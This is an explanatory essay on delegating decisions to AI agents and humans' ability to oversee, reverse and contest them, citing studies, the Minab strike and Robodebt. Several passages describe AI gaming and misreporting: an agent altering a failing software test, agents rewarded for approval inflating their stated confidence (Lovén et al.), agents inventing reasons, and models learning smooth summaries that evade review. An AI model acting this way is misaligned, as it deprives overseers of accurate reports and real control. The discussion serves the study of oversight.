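### The value of waiting

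Being able to undo an action is especially valuable when the delegator expects to learn something soon. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how much it will be worth undeveloped. If the development can't be undone, going ahead now gives up the chance to use what people learn later. Economists call the value of keeping that chance "option value".

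The same reasoning applies to an AI agent that can sign contracts. Suppose it can get a company a good price on a year's supply of packaging. The deal will gain the company 1,000 euros if its largest customer stays and lose it 3,000 euros if that customer leaves, and there is a 20% chance that the customer leaves. Signing now gains 0.8 × 1,000 − 0.2 × 3,000 = 200 euros on average, so an agent that considers only the average gain from signing now will sign.

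But the customer will announce its decision in a month, and the deal will still be worth 900 euros then if the customer stays. If the agent waits and signs only in that case, the company gains an average of 0.8 × 900 = 720 euros. Signing now therefore earns the company 520 euros less on average than waiting, even though the deal looks profitable. Arrow and Fisher showed that the option to wait has value even for someone who doesn't mind risk.

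If the supplier lets the company cancel for free within the month, the agent should sign now and cancel if the customer leaves. That gains 0.8 × 1,000 = 800 euros on average, more than either waiting or signing without the right to cancel. Making an action reversible can therefore let an agent act sooner. Reversibility is often better than an added approval step, because approval delays every action while cancellation takes effort only when something goes wrong.

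The ability to undo an action is useful only if someone learns of the problem before the undo window closes. Railway's 48-hour window would have been long enough for PocketOS, which contacted the company within ten minutes. It would not help if an agent filled in a database field wrongly and nobody looked at it until the end of the year.

Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. A stroke patient whose doctors wait a day for more information may lose abilities that prompt treatment would have saved. A cyberattack may do lasting damage if it spreads while an agent waits for permission to disconnect a computer. When acting and waiting both close off options, the delegator has to compare what would be lost in each case. A rule that agents should always wait when unsure could do a lot of harm.

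People can decide to hand a job to an AI model before they know everything. A company that can easily take the job back risks little by trying, because it can stop if the model makes too many errors. Being able to take the job back is worth less if, in the meantime, the company's employees forget how to do it or never learn.

### Whether people can take the work back

The best-known evidence that people lose skills this way comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that introduced an AI system to highlight possible polyps on the screen. The centres used the system on some days and switched it off on others. The study compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was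 introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after.

Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 27.6 years of experience on average.

This was a comparison over time, not a randomised trial, so something else may have changed. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that seasonal variation and other changes in the mix of patients could still explain some of it. The number of advanced adenomas, which are the most dangerous, showed no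 clear change, though they were too rare for the study to rule out a change.

Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors probably didn't lose decades of skill in three months. They may have become less attentive on days without the AI because they were used to it marking suspicious spots. That would be just as bad for patients on those days, but probably easier to reverse.

A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. It measured how often 13 Norwegian doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 5,013 colonoscopies performed before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped.

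| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change from before AI use to after it in either the less experienced or the experienced group. AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it, but they seem to have learned little from it that lasted.

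This study doesn't refute the Polish one. It wasn't randomised either, it measured polyps instead of adenomas, and some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase. For experienced doctors, its margin of error allows a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The Norwegian doctors had also stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors alternated between working with and without it. If the Polish decline was a lapse of attention, it might fade once doctors stop using AI permanently, but neither study tested this.

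Even if the decline is real, clinics may still be better off using AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points while doctors were using it. If AI raises detection by 8.1 points in examinations that use it and lowers it by 6 points in those that don't, overall detection rises when more than about 43% of examinations use AI. This is a rough estimate because the figures come from different clinics. A clinic that uses AI nearly all the time would probably still gain, but it would lose more if the system failed.

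People who have never learned a skill are in a different position from experts who might lose one. In January 2026, Anthropic published a randomised trial in which 52 mostly junior software developers had to write two small features with Trio, a Python library none of them knew. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the code for them. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on what they had just used.

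Developers who had worked with AI scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for those who had worked without it. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The developers without AI ran into more errors, and Anthropic suggests they learned from fixing them.

How people used the AI may also have mattered. Four participants left all the coding to it and scored 39% on average. Two others had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood the result, and scored 86%. These groups are tiny, and participants chose how to work, so the better scores may just reflect more curious or more able developers.

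The trial tested whether people learn a new skill, so it can't show whether experienced developers lose one. The quiz came right after a 35-minute task, and nobody knows whether the gap would last after a few months on the job. Participants had a chat assistant. An agent that does the whole job might leave them even less to learn from.

If the result holds over longer periods, a company could lose its ability to take work back even if no individual's skills decline. Its senior developers could still take over from the AI this year. In ten years many of them will have left, and their successors may never have learned to find faults in code they didn't write. Reviews would become less useful too. If the invoice reviewer's successor catches a quarter of the model's errors instead of half, reviewing an invoice where an irreversible error would cost 20,000 euros saves 50 euros on average instead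 of 100.

Some skills aren't worth preserving. Few people can still navigate by the stars, and hardly anyone needs to. Preserving a skill can also do harm, sometimes to people other than those practicing it. A clinic that switched its AI off for one examination in ten would find adenomas in about eight fewer patients per 1,000, based on the average from the trials. This might not even preserve the skill, since the Polish doctors regularly worked without AI and their detection rate on those days still fell.

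Doctors could instead practise on recorded examinations in which experts have already marked every polyp, which would give them feedback without making any patient worse off. The clinic could also use their scores to check whether their skills are declining. A company that relies on coding agents could similarly plant faults in a copy of its software and time how long its developers take to find them without AI.

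## Observability and the cost of checking

Developers who have kept their skills still can't correct an agent's mistake if they don't notice it. To notice it, they may need to know what the agent did, why it did it, or whether the result is good, and knowing one of these doesn't guarantee knowing the others. Suppose a homeowner asks an AI agent to hire someone to fix her roof. She can read every email it sent and see that it picked the second-cheapest of four roofers. It can tell her it chose that roofer for the ten-year guarantee, but she still won't know whether the roof will keep out the rain.

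Sometimes a delegator can judge the result without following the work. Lumbroso describes having AI models build a mobile app in a programming language he didn't know. He could test whether the app did what he had specified, but he would have needed someone else to verify the technical reasons the models gave for building it as they did.

A stated reason is most useful when someone can test it. In another of Lumbroso's examples, an agent merges two versions of a file and reports that it kept the newer one. That report gives a reviewer no reason to test. If the agent adds that the older version referred to a part of the program that no longer exists, the reviewer can check whether that is true, and may find out if the agent invented the reason.

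The most severe failures may also be the hardest to notice. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users about ways agents fail, and the failures users rated as more severe were also the ones they thought were harder to notice. These ratings are opinions and don't measure what people catch. The link may exist partly because an unnoticed failure can keep doing harm, which makes it more severe.

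### Worse deals that looked just as fair

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which people could see everything that mattered about a deal except whether it was good. Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about which belongings they wanted to sell and what they might buy. The employees' agents then posted listings and haggled on the company's Slack without consulting anyone.

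Anthropic ran this market four times with the same people. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Haiku 4.5 instead. Only one of the all-Opus runs counted. It produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people exchanged the actual goods.

Running the market several times let Anthropic compare prices for the same item. Among the 161 items that sold at least twice, Opus got sellers $2.68 more than Haiku and saved buyers $2.45. The median price was only $12. One seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

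Participants saw the results of all four runs but didn't know which model had represented them. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Averages near the midpoint could result from opposite complaints cancelling out, but participants' satisfaction with their deals didn't differ significantly either. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily arise by chance.

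Some participants may not have cared about a few dollars, especially when trading with colleagues. People would probably look harder at the price of a house, but a home seller sees only one outcome and never learns what a better agent would have got.

Experience wouldn't help much in detecting a gap this small. Suppose a trader knows the going rate for everything she sells, but the prices she gets vary around it with a standard deviation of $15. She would need about 120 sales to distinguish an average shortfall of $2.68 from chance. She could check much faster by asking a second agent what it would charge.

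### When checking is cheaper than doing

Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes most people a while, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes less than a minute. Similarly, a formal proof can take months to find, but a program can check each step. The delegator doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the proof, or even understand it. She does have to make sure that the theorem is the one she needed, since the program checks only the proof.

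Tomašev and colleagues call this property "verifiability" and put open-ended research at the other extreme. If an agent reports that nobody has ever tested a certain drug on children, one such study would refute the claim, but confirming it means repeating the search. For such tasks, the delegator needs either expensive checking or an agent she already has good reason to trust. Tomašev and colleagues add that for high-stakes work, the cost of monitoring an AI agent may make a human the cheaper choice.

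"Contract-first decomposition" is a proposed way to make more work checkable. Before handing over a task, the delegator decides how she will verify the result. If she has no practical way to do that, she splits the task into smaller and smaller parts until she can check each one.

For example, the owner of a small café chain asks an AI model whether to open a branch in Porto. She can't check a bare "yes" without redoing the research. She could instead ask for a list of competitors within 500 metres, typical rents, local wages and a forecast of customer numbers. She can check the list on a map, and the rents and wages against a few advertisements. She can test the forecasting method on one of her own branches, whose customer numbers she already knows. No check will settle whether the likely profit is worth the risk and the travelling, but she now knows that this is a judgment call and can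 make it herself.

Every part of a task can pass its check while the whole is still wrong. Suppose an agent moves a clinic's appointments to a new system, and the agreed check is that every date is valid. If the agent confuses the day with the month, an appointment on 3 April moves to 4 March, which still passes the check. Comparing fifty appointments with the old system would reveal the error. An agent may also exploit a badly chosen check, for instance by altering a software test that its code fails. Splitting a task therefore moves much of the delegator's effort from reviewing results to designing good checks, which is worthwhile mainly when she can reuse the checks many times.

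### Watching a machine that rarely fails

When results take a lot of time or money to check, organisations often have a person approve the machine's decisions instead. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examined this arrangement in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. A company automates a process because the machine controls it better than the operator does, then asks the operator to make sure the machine is working properly. If the machine processes more information than she can, and does so faster, she can't check its decisions as it makes them. She can only judge whether they look acceptable, even though the company automated the process because human judgment wasn't good enough.

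People are also bad at watching for rare faults. Experiments have shown that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since they can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can detect faults instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks.

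An operator who suddenly has to take over when an alarm sounds may also be out of practice, and has no time to get a feel for what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that people who ran a process by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do this. The automatic system may also have hidden the fault by compensating for it until it no longer could. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. She also thought that the most successful ones might need the most operator training, because their operators so rarely intervene. A much later review, Strauch's *Ironies of Automation*, found these problems still unresolved.

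Unlike a chemical plant, an AI agent can usually stop and wait while someone reads the record of what it did. But its user is more likely to face pages of plans, commands and explanations that arrive faster than she can read them, whereas a plant operator may watch a display on which nothing happens.

### Policies that require a human

Governments still rely on human approval. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and manuals. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, which an agency can avoid by having a person sign off. Others require that officials be free to overrule the algorithm. The strictest call for "meaningful" oversight. None defines the term, but they generally call for officials who have the power to overrule the algorithm, who understand how it works and who weigh all the relevant information.

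Green argues that the evidence supports none of these approaches. US judges regularly overrule risk scores, but often to detain people who would have been released based on their scores, and they tend to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Police in London thought matches from a live facial recognition system were correct three times as often as they actually were. Explanations can make people trust wrong advice more, and people still defer to automated systems even after training and explicit instructions to verify the output.

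Such a requirement can do harm as well as fail to help, because it makes a flawed tool look safe enough to adopt and shifts blame from the leaders who chose the tool to the official who signs. Green's example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence on the grounds that the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that if a score may only inform sentences that judges would have reached anyway, there is no reason to use it.

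This is a strong case against assuming that a reviewer will catch errors, but a weaker one against human review itself. Green also cites an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's mistakes. Green doesn't want to leave the decisions to algorithms either. Before adopting an algorithm, agencies would have to justify its use, show evidence that the planned oversight works and win public approval. It would be just as reasonable to require such evidence from a company that lists "human in the loop" among its safeguards.

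### What users approve and when they interrupt

By default, Claude Code asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of these requests and over time stop paying close attention, which the company calls "approval fatigue".

The 93% acceptance rate alone doesn't prove that users aren't paying attention. If 95% of requests are fine, a careful user will accept about 95% of them. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A user who accepts 93% refuses 70, and those 70 might include all 10 dangerous requests or none of them.

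Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced users approve fewer steps one by one but interrupt more. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and this rises to more than 40% by their 750th session. The share of turns in which they interrupt it rises from 5% to 9%. This increase may not all reflect closer monitoring, since about 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The figures also don't show how many errors users did not interrupt.

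Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions that agents took through its API, the connection that other companies' programs use to reach its models. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of them. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks but only 67% for the most complex, so people supervise less where errors are probably harder to spot. Only 0.8% of the actions, or about 8,000, seemed irreversible. These figures are rough estimates, because Claude classified each action with little information about the systems around it.

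Because few of an agent's actions are irreversible, asking for approval only before those may be a better use of people's attention. A user would see one request for every 125 actions and would have time to read each one. This works only if someone can tell in advance which actions are irreversible. PocketOS, which lost its database and backups in nine seconds, had misjudged which actions could be undone.

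Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) are more pessimistic, arguing in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". Endless requests for approval wear down people's attention, and leaving the work to the agent erodes the skills they need to judge it. Training could then make this worse. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, models will learn to write smooth summaries instead of plans people can examine.

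Their position paper is more convincing about attention than about skill. The colonoscopy studies, for example, conflict on whether doctors lose skill at all. The training loop could arise, but Mitchell and colleagues did not observe it. They also consider the objection that people will learn to supervise agents, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns pages to read, while an agent asks the user to authorise one step of a plan already under way. That difference is real, but the rise in interruptions suggests that users do adapt somewhat.

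Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies. Reviewers could record their own view before seeing the agent's, or review a finished batch of related changes instead of approving each one. Organisations could rotate reviewers, enforce breaks and make sure that nobody who benefits from an approval gives it.

They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether reviewers catch them. This is probably the most useful idea, because it directly measures how well reviewers catch errors, which is the purpose of requiring their approval. If a reviewer starts approving faster, she may have become careless or just more skilled, and planted errors can show which. Bainbridge warned that artificially raising a machine's failure rate would make operators distrust it. Telling reviewers afterwards which errors were planted should reduce that problem.

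### What an approver needs

Approval can work when the approver has expertise, time, independent judgment and the power to refuse. A hospital pharmacist who approves prescriptions drafted by an AI model has to know when a normal dose of a drug is dangerous for someone with failing kidneys, and she needs time to check the patient's kidney function. If she has to approve 400 prescriptions in an eight-hour shift, she has 72 seconds for each, which is enough for a routine repeat but not for a patient on nine drugs. Tomašev and colleagues think it is crucial to establish how many agents one expert can oversee without tiring or missing too many errors.

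A pharmacist who works out a dose before she sees the model's is less likely to be swayed by it. Her independence also depends on where she gets her information. If she and the model both rely on a record that omits the patient's penicillin allergy, they will both approve penicillin, and her check won't catch the mistake.

The power to refuse has to be usable. A pharmacist has less of this power than her job description gives her if her manager questions every refusal but never questions an approval.

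Having some of these doesn't make up for lacking the others. The 50 analysts in Anthropic's trial had relevant expertise and could reject anything the agent proposed, but they usually sided with it.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 100 children. US forces were planning strikes with the Maven Smart System, AI-enabled software from Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that a user can select a target the AI has detected, compare the available weapons and order the strike. A person therefore formally makes the decision. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

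It is well established that the strike hit a school. US responsibility is also well supported, though mostly by unnamed officials. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a report that a preliminary Pentagon investigation had found the United States at fault, possibly because it used outdated targeting data. The Decoder describes how the data may have stayed outdated. The site had once been a naval facility. In 2019 an analyst noted that it had changed, but the analyst's tool had no link to the official target database. People later reviewed the building several times without updating the entry.

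AI's role in the deadly strike on a school in Iran is disputed. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blamed people. The French news report *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine* says Bloomberg reported in September that Pentagon investigators had named over-reliance on Palantir's Maven software as one cause, along with faulty intelligence and old imagery. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time, and Anthropic's chief executive has said he doesn't know whether Claude played any part in the strike.

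An official account might settle some of this. Stewart and Ali reported in July that lawmakers had demanded the Pentagon's findings (*Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). The Pentagon had still not released its review in September (Erfan, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, 2026).

The competing explanations can both be true, since some people can fail to correct a database and others can then rely too much on software that quickly passes along the old entry. In either case, the people who approved the target lacked independent information. Semafor notes that public sources showed a school at the site and that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. But reviewers who had only the outdated record would have had little reason to doubt the target, even with more time to study it.

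We may never know what AI contributed to some military strikes. According to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), the US military told investigators looking into a different strike that it has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in specific strikes. Without a record of when it used AI, the military can't compare errors in AI-assisted strikes with those in other strikes to find out whether the software makes such errors more or less likely.

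### Whether an agent's own confidence helps

An approver with little time might focus on the actions an agent is least sure about. Agents seem to have some sense of difficulty. Anthropic found that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though not necessarily at the right moments. But Tomašev and colleagues point out that models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong.

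Using a model's stated confidence to decide which of its actions need approval can make that stated confidence less accurate. In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) consider an agent whose reward depends both on reporting its confidence accurately and on being free to act. They prove that when the agent can't do some tasks reliably, it can't fully achieve three things at once: choosing the most useful action, reporting its confidence accurately and acting without asking.

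A simple case shows why. Let *p* be the agent's true chance of success and *r* the chance it reports. It may act alone only if *r* is at least 0.9, and its reward is

−(*r* − *p*)² + 0.05 if it may act, or −(*r* − *p*)² if it may not.

If the model's true chance of success is 80%, it scores 0 for an honest report. If it claims 90%, it loses 0.01 for inaccuracy but gains 0.05 for acting, so it scores higher by exaggerating. The same is true whenever its true chance is between about 68% and 90%. If those chances are evenly spread, the actions whose chances it inflates to 90% will succeed only about 79% of the time, so they will fail about twice as often as the approver expects.

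A gentler rule, under which the chance of approval equals the stated confidence, doesn't remove the incentive to exaggerate. This agent will still overstate its confidence by 2.5 percentage points, and some very risky actions will get through by luck. Lovén and colleagues also found the predicted overstatement in experiments with three families of open-weight models. Outcomes can eventually expose an exaggeration, but detecting one half as large takes about four times as many outcomes.

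None of this shows that today's agents exaggerate for this reason. The result holds only if something rewards the agent for getting approval. A company that sets a 90% threshold for a model it bought hasn't created such a reward, but a developer who trains models on users' approvals may have. One remedy Lovén and colleagues propose is to separate roles. For example, a second model that gains nothing from approval could estimate the chance of success.

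### Sampling and outcome audits

Defenders of delegation can reply that nobody needs to review every case. Reviewing 10,000 decisions for 20 seconds each takes about 56 hours. In the same time, reviewers could spend almost 17 minutes on each of 200 randomly chosen decisions, long enough to open the files and consult other sources. If 2% of the decisions are wrong, the reviewers will almost certainly find some errors and be able to roughly estimate the error rate.

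Audits can also reveal problems that case-by-case review would miss. Lumbroso discusses a study of sentencing in Virginia, where judges departed from the same risk score in ways that varied with the defendant's race. Each sentence might have looked reasonable on its own, and the pattern appeared only when researchers analysed many together. But because judges didn't have to record their reasons in a form that others could assess, the study couldn't show which sentences were unjustified.

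Sampling is much worse at catching rare disasters. If one decision in 1,000 is catastrophic, a sample of 200 has only an 18% chance of including one. Audits also happen after the fact, so even a perfect one can't undo an irreversible decision, though it can improve later ones. The case for replacing approval with audits is therefore strong for frequent, reversible decisions and weak for irreversible ones such as air strikes.

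Audits also need outcomes that someone can judge. A bank finds out whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the people it turned away would have. It could find out by lending to a small random share of them and accepting some extra defaults. Anthropic could measure how much its employees lost by having weaker agents only because it had run the same market more than once. Similarly, a company that buys supplies through an agent could give a random tenth of its orders to a different agent and compare the prices.

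## Contestability and the people affected

It may be wrong to let an AI model decide loan applications if the people it rejects can't challenge the refusal and have it changed, even if the model is accurate and the bank monitors it closely. A bank seldom learns which rejected applicants would have repaid, but those applicants often know that it made a mistake. One may have a payslip that contradicts the income on file, and another may never have had the debt that a credit agency lists under her name.

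One reason to let people contest a model's decisions is that a mistake can cost them more than it costs the organisation using the model. Suppose a bank uses a model to decide mortgage applications, 2% of the model's refusals are wrong, and a check costs 50 euros and finds half of the errors. If a wrong refusal costs the bank 600 euros in lost interest, a check saves it 0.02 × 0.5 × 600 = 6 euros on average, so it sensibly doesn't check. But if a wrong refusal also costs the applicant 10,000 euros because she loses the flat she was buying, a check saves the two of them 106 euros on average, which is more than it costs. The bank can therefore see everything its model does and still have no reason to look for errors that are well worth correcting. The applicant has a reason to object, but this only helps if someone will consider her objection.

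### What a challenge needs

A refused applicant needs five things to challenge the decision, and the bank can fail her on any of them.

| Part | What she needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | To know that the bank refused her and that a model played a part | The website quietly stops offering her loans |
| Reasons | To know which facts counted against her | The bank cites "internal criteria" |
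| Route of appeal | Somewhere to send her payslips, and a date for the answer | A chatbot repeats the refusal |
| Reviewer | Someone who can reach a different result | An employee can only confirm that the software ran correctly |
| Remedy | The loan, or compensation, and a corrected record | The bank apologises but leaves the false debt on file |

If each of the five parts works for 80% of people with a good case, and failures are independent, only about 33% of them (0.8⁵) get a result.

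An explanation provides only the second part. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) describes an applicant who learns that a lender refused her because of a short credit history and high debts. She understands the decision, but she can't check the lender's figures, find out whether different figures would have changed the result, or compare herself with similar applicants.

Reversibility is also different from contestability. The bank could easily reverse its refusal of her loan by changing one field in its system, but she can't make it do so. If she wins an appeal after the seller has sold the flat to someone else, the decision was contestable, but its main effect can no longer be reversed.

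Some reasons are much easier to challenge than others. Lumbroso calls a reason contestable when the person given it is also told what would overturn it. A loan applicant told only "Your debts are too high" has little to challenge. If the bank tells her it counted repayments of 1,150 euros a month and would have approved the loan at 900, she can show that 300 euros of that is her former husband's debt.

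Stewart would go further and let people test a system by changing the inputs and seeing whether the result changes. Something like this happened in a US case against the tutoring company iTutorGroup, which settled for $365,000 in 2023. Its hiring software rejected an applicant, who then applied again with a later date of birth and got an interview. But people could also use such tests to learn which false answers get a loan, so Stewart would allow only licensed representatives to run them in high-risk areas.

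Stewart also collected 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions. In those that had ended, people with at least some evidence about the system won 101 of 109 cases, and people with none won 1 of 11. As Stewart acknowledges, the gap almost certainly reflects which cases reach court. The coding may also have widened it. In borderline cases, Stewart counted people as having some evidence if they could make specific, testable claims, which is easier for someone with a strong case. In six cases against online platforms, people had full access to the evidence but lost because US law shields platforms from liability.

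Lawmakers also have to choose how much of this procedure to spell out. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for an individual right to challenge AI decisions in addition to system-wide regulation such as audits. They classify such rights by whether they consist of precise rules or broad standards, and by whether they mainly guarantee a procedure or also give people substantive rights. One of their case studies, the US Fair Credit Billing Act, sets precise rules. A cardholder has 60 days to dispute a charge, the card company has at most 90 days to resolve the dispute, and it can't collect the disputed amount in the meantime. European data protection law grants a right to contest certain automated decisions but sets no timetable for the appeal. Precise rules are easier to apply to millions of cases and harder for a company to weaken, while broad standards work better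 for unusual cases.

*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink et al., 2023) reviews research on how to build AI systems that people can challenge. It recommends planning for challenges before building a system, partly because an appeal can only react to harm that has already happened. It also stresses that reviewers need the authority to change a decision and more information than the system gave them. For government systems, Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* recommends letting people raise relevant facts that the system left out. For example, if the law grants a benefit for "medical necessity", an applicant should be able to prove that necessity in ways the software doesn't consider.

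### Whether the case survives a more accurate AI

Even a very accurate model makes errors, and appeals can correct them. But as Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* points out, adding human review to even a simple algorithm tends to produce more mistakes. Suppose the bank's model refuses 1,000 people, 50 of them wrongly. A reviewer reverses 60% of the wrong refusals but also 10% of the right ones. If she reviews all 1,000, she corrects 30 errors and makes 95 new ones.

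If *w* is the share of reviewed refusals that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong refusals she reverses and *f* the share of right ones she reverses, review reduces the number of errors only when

*w* × *d* > (1 − *w*) × *f*.

For this reviewer, *w* has to exceed one in seven. A better model lowers *w*, so the objection gets stronger as AI improves.

Appeals differ from routine review, though, because the people affected choose which cases the reviewer sees. If 30 of the 50 people wrongly refused appeal, along with 70 of the other 950, then *w* is 30%. The reviewer corrects 18 errors and makes 7. Appellants may also bring documents that the model never had, which should help her tell wrong refusals from correct ones. The error-correction argument therefore still holds when the AI is more accurate, as long as people have some idea of when a decision about them is wrong. It supports letting the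 AI decide first and a person hear appeals, rather than having people do the whole job.

The argument from respect is that someone whose life is changed by a decision is owed an answer to her objections, even if the decision turns out to be right. Like Weizenbaum's argument, it doesn't depend on error rates.

A harder question is whether a person can give up the right to appeal. If a bank offered a cheaper loan to anyone who waived appeals, many people would accept. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) argues that nobody should induce vulnerable people to give up basic rights, even if a calculation shows they would be better off. This is convincing for welfare benefits, where an applicant who needs the money can't walk away, but much less so for a phone contract that a customer could get from another company.

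The argument from legitimacy is about whether people have good reason to accept a decision that goes against them. This is a stronger aim than making people feel fairly treated, which a polite but useless appeal might achieve. Greater accuracy is one reason to accept a decision. But an error rate measures errors against a standard that the institution chose, and that standard may be unfair or illegal. A more accurate model does not fix the standard, but people affected by a decision can question it. Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how important this ability can be.

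### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used simple automation, not a capable AI model, to claim back welfare payments. The software took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what they had reported each fortnight. If the figures didn't match and the person couldn't prove their actual earnings, the government could raise a debt against them.

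The method fails for anyone whose income varies. Suppose a student earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half a year, then loses his job and correctly claims benefits for the other half. The average is 1,000 dollars a fortnight, so he seems to have hidden 1,000 dollars of income in each of the 13 fortnights when he earned nothing. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned, the software calculates a debt of 6,500 dollars that he doesn't owe.

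People had to disprove these debts with payslips that were often years old. Early letters didn't properly explain the averaging, and they left out the responsible team's phone number to steer people to a website. When a Federal Court judge approved a settlement in 2021, he said the government had unlawfully claimed 1.76 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people, an average of more than 4,000 dollars each. The government had collected about 751 million dollars of that.

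The royal commission into Robodebt reported in July 2023 and called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". By its figures, the scheme was supposed to save billions but saved 406 million dollars and cost 971 million, a net loss of 565 million. Refunds couldn't undo all the harm. The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had taken their own lives after the department pursued them for debts.

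The case is important here because people did challenge their debts successfully. From early 2017, members of an independent tribunal ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department accepted these rulings in those individual cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. It did not appeal, so the issue did not reach a level of the tribunal that published its decisions. When Madeleine Masterton took the government to court, it reduced her debt to zero and argued that there was nothing left to decide. The government did not concede that a debt based on averaging alone was unlawful until November 2019, in a case Deanna Amato brought with the help of legal aid lawyers.

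People who reached the tribunal had every element of a challenge listed above, including a remedy and a reviewer with real power. The scheme still ran for more than two years after the first rulings. When an institution uses the same method for thousands of decisions, a successful challenge to that method has to lead it to recheck the other cases.

A better model would not necessarily have helped. It might have flagged that an annual total can't show what someone earned in a given fortnight, but officials had already ignored a 2014 warning from government lawyers that the plan didn't fit the law. If they had ignored the model's warning too, the debts it issued would still have been unlawful, though with fewer arithmetical mistakes.

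### What the law provides in December 2026

In the European Union, a refused applicant's main protection is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in effect since 2018. It restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the applicant can demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

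The word "solely" left a large gap, because a lender could buy a score from a credit agency and have an employee sign the refusal. The agency could then say that the lender made the decision, and the lender could say that it couldn't explain the score. In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice largely closed this gap by ruling that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that had refused to tell a woman who had been denied a loan how it weighted her data, calling this a trade secret.

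In Dun & Bradstreet Austria, decided in February 2025, a phone company had refused a woman a contract worth about ten euros a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the credit check had actually used her data, and that a complex formula was not enough. An explanation might be sufficient if it showed how different data would have changed the result. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides what the person affected may see.

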